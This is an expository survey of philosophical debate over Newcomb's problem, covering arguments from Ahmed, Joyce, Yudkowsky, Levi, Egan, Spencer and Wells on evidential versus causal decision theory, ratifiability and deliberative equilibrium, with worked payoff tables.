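Philosophers remain divided. In PhilPapers' latest *Survey Results*, for 2020, 39 percent of 1,071 respondents favored two boxes, 31 percent favored one, and 31 percent gave another answer. But *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* lists 73 percent for two boxes and 21 percent for one among 48 decision theorists.

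### Ahmed on foreseeable riches

Arif Ahmed defended the challenge in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), which Joyce reviewed in *The Journal of Philosophy* (2016). Schwarz quotes the central passages in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a commentary on the book. Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best whatever is in the box, but says this "looks beside the point". In his view, causal theorists merely have an intuition that it matters how things would be if one acted otherwise, and they keep it even though people who ignore such considerations consistently do better.

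One difficulty for Ahmed is a version of the problem, due to Gibbard and Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of both EDT and CDT take both boxes whatever they see. A reliable predictor therefore leaves them only $1,000, while people who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see it usually find a million. If "Why ain'cha rich?" is a good objection to CDT in the original problem, it is also a good objection to EDT in this one.

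Ahmed answers that a person who sees an empty box and a person who sees a full one have different evidence and so face different choices. He counts only riches that the agent could foresee from the evidence they had at the time. Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a decision rule by its expected payoff under ordinary conditional probabilities, which assumes EDT. Schwarz compares only people for whom everything beyond their control is the same, including the contents of the box. By this standard, two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. He admits that he has no neutral defense of this standard either, and concludes that arguments from riches beg the question whichever side makes them.

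Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, later argued directly against the claim about opportunities. He starts from an example modeled on Harry Frankfurt's. Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a brain pattern that always occurs before a person decides to vote for McCain. If it detected the pattern, Black would make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Many philosophers hold that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

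Ahmed then changes the voting machine into one that pays money. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that precedes pressing M, Black resets the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing O corresponds to two-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. By the standard on which he had no opportunity to vote for McCain, he also had no opportunity to press M without receiving the million. But he had an opportunity to press M, since nobody interfered with his choice. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to make a million, so he cannot give Rachel's excuse.

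A causal theorist can answer that the pattern was absent, and that Jones would have received nothing if he had pressed M in its absence. This answer commits the theorist to saying that people in Frankfurt cases have opportunities that many philosophers think they lack. Ahmed accepts that his conclusion is conditional. His argument does not work against a causal theorist who never accepted the usual reading of those cases.

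### Envying a choice

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) quotes the exchange between Rachel and Irene and takes Irene's side. He proposes that a rational agent never envies another person's "mere choices". One might envy someone's genes if the predictor rewarded genes, but this predictor rewards everyone who takes one box, whatever their reasoning. Yudkowsky infers that Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, and he advises, "Just do the act you envy."

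In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to answer Lewis's reply. A dilemma that paid only people who choose the alphabetically first option because it comes first would be unfair to everyone else. They argue that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the decision she foresees, so she penalizes people for two-boxing rather than for being rational.

However, if Rachel refused the money as Irene does while her own account was empty, she would get nothing, because she lacks Irene's deposit. Yudkowsky can reply that a Rachel who refused the money would have been someone the psychologist expected to refuse. That is correct as a forecast about people who refuse. Lewis observed that one-boxers find conditionals of this kind convincing ("if I take one box I will be a millionaire"), while two-boxers ask what would happen if they acted differently and the past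 stayed the same. The principle about envy will therefore persuade only someone who already prefers the one-boxers' way of supposing an act.

Chappell, in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing a disposition with a choice. Ideally, Rachel would have Irene's disposition when the predictor examines her and then unexpectedly take both boxes. Chappell adapts a story by Derek Parfit to show the difference. Tom always carries out his threats, and he makes Joe shine his shoes by threatening to blow both men up. Joe takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see this and leaves him alone, until one day a mental glitch causes Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat and both men die. Acting on the disposition that day was disastrous, even though it had been worth acquiring.

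Joe's case refutes the claim that acting on a good disposition is always rational. A one-boxer may still think Newcomb's problem is different, because Joe dies only when Tom malfunctions, whereas Irene profits when the predictor works as intended. But the predictor's accuracy explains only why the disposition to take one box is profitable, not what Irene gains by leaving the $1,000 once the money is in her account.

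### A game that followers of EDT lose

Causal theorists have also looked for cases in which their opponents end up poorer. Arntzenius (2007) dismissed the challenge in *No Regrets*, using an example that Meacham describes. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether they will win it. Followers of EDT always bet on the Red Sox, because they gain more that way if they are going to win and lose less if they are going to lose. Over ten games they can expect to lose $7, while followers of CDT, who always bet on the Yankees, can expect to gain $7. Ahmed replies, as he does about the transparent boxes, that the Red Sox bet has the better foreseeable return given what the bettor has just learned.

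Wells considers this example ingenious but unsound and offers his own, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which they will do and has set a light:

- If the box holds the check and she predicted "free", the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and she predicted "buy", the light is off.
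- In the other two cases, she tossed another coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light at no cost before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the news values after looking are:

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

Eva, who follows EDT, would buy the box after looking at the light, whatever it showed. Before she looks, though, buying has a news value of −$2,000, while taking the box for free has a news value of $1,000. Eva foresees that she will buy if she looks, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 on average. Casey, who follows CDT, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determines the box's contents for both of them, so Eva cannot blame her losses on worse opportunities.

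Ahmed replies to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He denies that Wells's example is a single decision problem in which followers of EDT do worse. He derives four problems from it and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers his own case, in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as followers of EDT but end up poorer.

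One could dispute whether Eva and Casey face the same choice at the start, since Eva knows that looking will lead her to buy and Casey knows that it won't. A causal theorist will answer that this difference comes from the theories they follow and doesn't excuse Eva's loss. Wells also considers the objection that Eva would do just as well if she could commit in advance to looking and then taking the box for free. He responds that Casey can't commit in advance either and still comes out ahead.

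### Wealth held and wealth created

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* still links rationality to money. The paper is a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, who eventually decides that a good choice is one that creates wealth, regardless of how much the chooser ends up with. She points out that an heir's fortune does not prove that he invests wisely.

To measure the wealth an act A creates when the only alternative is B, Chloe compares them in each state and weights the differences by the probabilities given A:

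Σₛ P(S/A) × (u(O[A, S]) − u(O[B, S])).

In Newcomb's problem, this comes to $1,000 for two-boxing and −$1,000 for one-boxing. On average, a two-boxer finds $101,000 and takes all of it, while a one-boxer finds $901,000 and leaves $1,000 behind.

Erica objects that her fortune rose by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by only $1,000. Chloe answers with a version of the game in which the million goes into the player's bank account the day before the choice, much as in Joyce's story. Erica's fortune would then not change when she chose, though the two games are alike in every relevant respect. Erica remains unconvinced because she thinks it is enough that leaving the $1,000 is evidence of the million.

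Chloe's rule is stronger than Joyce needs, and it can favor the choice that leaves people poorer. In another game, envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 only if a predictor with 90 percent accuracy forecast that the player would take Y. People who take X average $10 but could have had $20 from Y. People who take Y get $20 but could have averaged $90 from X. Chloe's rule favors X because taking X forgoes $10 on average, while taking Y forgoes $70.

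Noonan (2015) rejects any defense of this kind in *Two-boxing is irrational*. He argues that once an agent expects to two-box, the only aim that could justify doing so is to get more than they would get by one-boxing. Such an aim, he says, can justify an act only if it yields another aim that can be stated without referring to what would have happened. Chloe and Joyce, however, think that comparing an act with what would otherwise have happened is simply how one finds out what the act contributes.

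### Binding oneself before the prediction

The two sides agree about what to do before the predictor has acted. Suppose Rachel can bind herself irrevocably to one-boxing, and the predictor is right nine times in ten about people who do. Binding herself would help cause the predictor to fill the box, so its efficacy value is $900,000. If she stays unbound, she expects to take both boxes later and average $101,000. By Joyce's rule, she should therefore pay anything up to $799,000 to bind herself. This fits her admission that it would have been better to be the refusing type. If she cannot bind herself completely but can change her character, the same reasoning favors changing it.

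After the prediction is made, following EDT can cost an agent up to the same sum. In a case that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent may look inside the opaque box for free or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she knows that after looking she would take both boxes, and that people who take both usually find the opaque box empty. A follower of CDT looks, since she will take both boxes either way.

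Causal theorists cannot answer every version of the challenge by appealing to binding. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that bad results don't count against a decision theory if they arise only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle and adds that it would not save CDT anyway, because the predictor might make her forecast before the agent is born, so that nothing the agent does could influence it. Joyce can still say that the million was never available to the agent, but not that she should have bound herself before the forecast.

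## Predicting one's own choice and choosing what one will regret

Joyce's defense of two-boxing assumes that the agent in Newcomb's problem has a choice to make. Richard Jeffrey came to doubt this. He wanted a decision theory without causal notions, and he first tried to make EDT recommend two-boxing by requiring that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best when the agent supposes she has decided on it. He later lost confidence in this approach and argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. In his view, the agent knows so much about how her acts correlate with the contents of the box that she cannot regard her choice as a cause of what follows, and so cannot see herself as free. If he was right, Newcomb's problem is not a counterexample to EDT, because the agent has no decision to make.

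Joyce replied in 2007 that Jeffrey had overlooked how closely an agent's beliefs about her present act are tied to the causes of that act. If she becomes convinced that she will take both boxes, her conviction helps cause her to take them, so it is new evidence that she will. This evidence can outweigh anything she knew beforehand about what people like her tend to do. Joyce concludes that someone who sees her choice as free may, while making it, hold beliefs about what she will do that depart from her earlier evidence. He calls this the evidential autonomy thesis, which Liu and Price discuss in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). The thesis covers only acts that she is deliberating about now and that she thinks depend entirely on her decision.

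### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Isaac Levi summed up a related objection in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" and restated the argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose an agent can do either a or b and prefers a. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she does a. She can make sure of winning, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. If betting rates measure credences, she is therefore certain that she will do a. But Levi holds that an agent can deliberate only about acts she considers serious possibilities, so b is no longer an option. The only options left are ones it would be rational to choose, so a theory of rational choice has nothing to rule out.

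Levi concludes that agents should not assign credences to their current options. He allows that they could do so without contradiction if they never used those credences to calculate expected values, but he thinks the credences would then be useless. In Newcomb's problem, the news value of one-boxing depends on P(full/one-box). If the agent knows only how likely each choice is given each prediction, she also needs a credence in each prediction to calculate that probability, and the laws of probability then give her a credence in each choice. Levi infers that Newcomb problems are not proper decision problems.

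In *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002), Joyce answers that CDT does not force agents to predict their own acts, and that Levi's argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. A bet on an act a gives the agent a new reason to do a, so it can't be used to measure how likely she thought a was without the bet. Joyce takes this to show that such credences are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

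Joyce agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning. He instead uses credences about one's own choices to explain how deliberation causes action. As A comes to look better than the alternatives, the agent grows more confident that she will decide on A, and when she is certain of it, she has decided. Following Elizabeth Anscombe and David Velleman, he holds that these beliefs are self-fulfilling, so the agent has evidence for them at each stage.

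Liu and Price think the dispute between Joyce and Levi is largely verbal. Levi uses "prediction" for a belief based on ordinary evidence, and Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent may set such evidence aside. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief, while Levi's side treats intentions and beliefs as different kinds of state. Both sides accept that someone who asks "What am I going to do now?" normally answers by considering what to do, without consulting evidence about herself. Liu and Price would strengthen Joyce's thesis that a deliberating agent may ignore this evidence, because they think she has stopped treating the question as one about evidence.

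This explains much of the exchange. But Levi also concludes that Newcomb problems are not proper decisions, and Joyce rejects that conclusion regardless of what counts as an intention. Joyce's later work requires agents to draw conclusions about the world from how likely they are to act in a certain way, a requirement that goes beyond terminology.

Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, objects to the idea of self-fulfilling belief itself. Her example is Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading. Tamsin's partner tells her that she will decide to go to bed. She believes it, and the belief causes her to go to bed. On Joyce's account, she has the same freedom over this belief as over a decision, although she formed it from testimony. Fernandes also argues that someone can be justified in holding a belief without having been justified in forming it. Suppose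 a boy, Carlo, gets whatever present he expects for Christmas, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Any expectation he formed would come true, but he has no grounds for forming one rather than another.

The example of Carlo is a problem for the reply to Jeffrey, because Joyce needs the agent to be entitled to set evidence aside before she has decided. Fernandes suggests that agents instead seem free partly because they don't yet know what they will decide, though she does not share Levi's view that they can have no credences about their decision. Joyce could use Fernandes's account in the usual Newcomb problem, where the agent knows that the predictor is reliable but not what she will choose. The account would not help with an agent who already knows what she will choose.

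Joyce's 2018 chapter on Newcomb problems explicitly links the act to the past. According to Gallow's review of the volume containing the chapter, *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Joyce sets five conditions for a true Newcomb problem. One is that each act has an associated brain state, and the agent is certain that she will do the act if and only if she was in that state earlier. Another is that she believes the prediction correlates with the brain state. Joyce also excludes backward causation, and his conditions guarantee that EDT and CDT disagree. An agent who thinks her choice may be unpredictable, or that it causes the earlier prediction, therefore faces a different problem. The definition makes Jeffrey's worry harder to avoid, since the agent must see herself as free while being certain that her act matches an earlier state of her brain.

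### Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases in which an act is evidence about its own effects, and argued that CDT gives the wrong answer in them. In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Killing him would be good for her, but shooting and missing would be very bad. A brain lesion makes people more likely to attempt murder and makes their hands shake, so most people who shoot miss.

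Joyce's 2012 paper on regret and instability gives Mary a credence of 0.2 that she has the lesion. People with the lesion shoot with a probability of 0.8, and people without it with a probability of 0.1. The payoffs are:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

The efficacy value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, higher than the 0 for refraining. But Mary's credence that she will shoot is only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and her credence in the lesion given that she shoots is 0.16/0.24, or two thirds. If she supposes she has decided to shoot, shooting is worth about −16.7, so she would rather refrain. If she supposes she has decided to refrain, her credence in the lesion is only about 0.05 and shooting is worth about 7.9, so she would rather shoot, and neither act is ratifiable.

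Egan claims that CDT requires Mary to shoot and that refraining is the only rational choice. Joyce rejected both claims in his 2009 talk. He said that CDT requires Mary to value her acts by her current beliefs, but lets her act on those values only when her beliefs include all the available evidence about what her acts would cause. In the 2012 paper he limits this to evidence she can get for free. A blackjack player who can see the dealer's face-down card for free shouldn't play the current odds without looking. Similarly, Mary shouldn't act on the score of 2, because it leaves out free evidence. She can notice that she now prefers to shoot, which makes it more likely that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion.

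Joyce uses a model of deliberation due to Brian Skyrms. At each step, the agent becomes more confident of doing acts that are better than her current overall expectation and less confident of doing acts that are worse. If Mary keeps her views about how strongly each act indicates the lesion, her values change with her confidence as follows:

| Credence that she will shoot | Credence in the lesion | Efficacy value of shooting |
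|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 7.9 |
| 0.24 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | −4.4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | −16.7 |

If shooting looks better than refraining, Mary becomes more confident that she will shoot, which lowers the value of shooting. The reverse happens if shooting looks worse. Her credence in the lesion settles at 0.25, where 10 − 40 × P(lesion) = 0. She is then in a *deliberative equilibrium*, in which further thought about her own leanings no longer changes the values of her acts.

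Mary could instead keep her views about how strongly the lesion disposes people to shoot. At equilibrium, her credence in the lesion would still be 0.25, but her credence in shooting would be 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.275 rather than 0.32. In the 2009 talk, Joyce associated this way of updating with a compatibilist view of free will, on which Mary can be free even though the lesion influences her act. He preferred this way of updating for Murder Lesion, but said he had no principled argument against the other.

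At equilibrium, shooting and refraining both have a value of 0, so Joyce permits either. Mary will regret whichever she chooses, because deciding on it gives her evidence that the other would have been better. But she doesn't have that evidence while the choice is still open, and the prospect of regret doesn't favor either act.

An example by Skyrms, which Spencer and Wells discuss, shows that insisting on ratifiable acts can also be costly. A reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

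| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| Take K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Only J is ratifiable, since an agent who has decided on K would rather have L, and vice versa. But J pays about $1, while K and L pay about $9 each, so avoiding regret over one dollar seems a poor reason to choose J and give up about eight.

### Arntzenius and Armendt on equilibrium

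Arntzenius takes regret more seriously than Joyce does. He holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, and he considers instability a real problem for CDT. Armendt explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) that Arntzenius requires a rational agent to be in equilibrium at all times and to perform a mixed act that matches their credences. If Mary's credence that she will shoot is 0.32, she would in effect shoot with a probability of 0.32, whereas Joyce lets her simply shoot or refrain.

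Joyce doubts that randomizing solves the problem. Suppose Mary uses a device that fires with probability p, independently of the lesion. At her original credence of 0.2, using the device has a value of 2p, which is less than the value of 2 for simply shooting, so the mixed act isn't ratifiable either. Someone might also penalize her for randomizing, or she might ignore the device's result.

Armendt thinks that CDT needs no rule about equilibrium. According to CDT, Mary should shoot given her initial beliefs and refrain once she thinks she probably has the lesion, and each verdict is right for her beliefs at the time. He suspects that Egan's intuition comes from stopping after one step of deliberation, since another step would favor shooting again. Joyce has suggested loss aversion as a possible explanation of the intuition. Armendt also points out that deliberation takes time, so it can be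 rational to act before reaching equilibrium. Joyce would agree when the drawbacks of deliberating further are large enough. For ordinary use, Armendt recommends a shortcut that suits all three accounts, which is to simply pick an option once you see that deliberation will end in a tie.

### Why two-boxing is stable

Joyce's treatment of Murder Lesion might seem to threaten two-boxing, because an agent who leans toward two-boxing also gets bad news about her situation. But this news does not change which act is better. Suppose that Mary gets 10 for a hit, 1 for a miss and 0 for refraining. Shooting is then worth

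10 × (1 − P(lesion)) + 1 × P(lesion) = 10 − 9 × P(lesion),

which is at least 1 whatever she believes. As she grows more confident that she will shoot, she expects less from it, but she never has a reason to turn back.

In Newcomb's problem too, deciding on either act changes the agent's credence that the opaque box is full. But two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead whatever that credence is, so it is the only ratifiable act, and the dominance argument for it still holds at the end of deliberation. The tie in Murder Lesion arises because the better act there depends on a state, and the agent's own leanings are evidence about that state.

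### Two vials and a coin

Joyce's 2018 chapter also discusses cases, first devised by Arif Ahmed, in which an agent who follows CDT will not pay even a small fee to avoid a predictor. In Gallow's version, you must drink one of two vials. An evil genius has put poison in the one she predicted you would choose, and she is right 60 percent of the time. For a small fee, you may let a coin decide, and she cannot predict how it will land. Paying raises your chance of surviving from 40 percent to 50 percent.

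Suppose survival is worth 100 and the fee costs 1. The news value of choosing either vial yourself is 40 and that of using the coin is 49, so EDT recommends the coin. For CDT, let x be your credence that the poison is in the left vial. The left vial is then worth 100(1 − x) and the right vial 100x. At least one is always worth 50 or more, which exceeds the coin's 49, so CDT never recommends the coin. Deliberation leads you to x = 1/2, where each vial is worth 50.

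This equilibrium is hard to leave by rational choice. If you start to choose the left vial, you get evidence that it contains the poison, and the right one looks better. Joyce answers that you *pick* a vial rather than choose one. Picking is an arational process that selects among equally good acts without responding to differences in their value, so the new evidence doesn't stop it.

Joyce suggests that the coin appeals to people because they confuse this decision with one in which you choose now between using the coin and picking a vial yourself later. In that case CDT does recommend paying for the coin. Declining it would cause a later pick that has a 60 percent chance of killing you, so declining is worth only 40.

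Gallow finds this defense compelling in many ways but cannot see why the two decisions should differ. In both, picking happens after rational deliberation has ended and is correlated with poison. Joyce can reply that picking is not itself an option in the three-way decision. The options are the left vial, the right vial and the coin, and at equilibrium each vial has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Gallow anticipates this reply and thinks it leaves CDT with the strange advice that you may pick between the vials but should avoid putting yourself in a position to do so.

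### The Frustrater

Spencer and Wells use money to make a similar case. In the Frustrater, you may take an envelope containing $40, box A or box B. If a reliable predictor predicted that you would take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she predicted that you would take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so their efficacy values add up to $100 and at least one is worth $50 or more. That is more than the envelope's $40, so CDT never recommends the envelope, which Spencer and Wells think rationality requires you to take.

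They also argue that a causal theorist cannot explain away such losses as Rachel does. In a variant, you press a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100, the other pays nothing, and using your right hand earns an extra $5. The predictor puts the $100 behind the button she expects you not to press, and she is right 90 percent of the time about right-handed presses but only half the time about left-handed ones. People who use their right hand average $15, while those who use their left average $50. But whichever button you press, using your right hand earns $5 more, so CDT recommends it. Everyone has the same $105 available, whereas in Newcomb's problem one-boxers usually have $1 million more available than two-boxers do.

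A two-boxer might therefore want a theory that recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, combine the two problems to show how hard this is. You may take box A, box B or the envelope, or pay $20 for the envelope. One predictor frustrates choices between the boxes, which now hold $200 between them. Another adds $40 to the envelope and to each box if she foresaw that you would pay. Your net gains are:

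| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted free envelope | Predicted paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Borchert and Spencer argue that anyone with both intuitions should take the envelope for free. Paying for it is like one-boxing, since it costs $20 and doesn't cause the extra $40 to be there. The boxes are as frustrating as before. But with perfect predictors, paying has the highest news value, at $60 compared with $40 for the free envelope. At least one box always has an efficacy value at least $60 higher than the free envelope's. No weighted average of news value and efficacy value favors the free envelope either. Two theories designed partly to satisfy both intuitions also fail here, since Gallow's recommends a box and Spencer's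 recommends paying.

Joyce's version of CDT avoids this conflict because it implies that the intuition about the envelope is wrong. Under this version, the agent in the original Frustrater should take a box, which will usually be empty, and leave the $40 behind.
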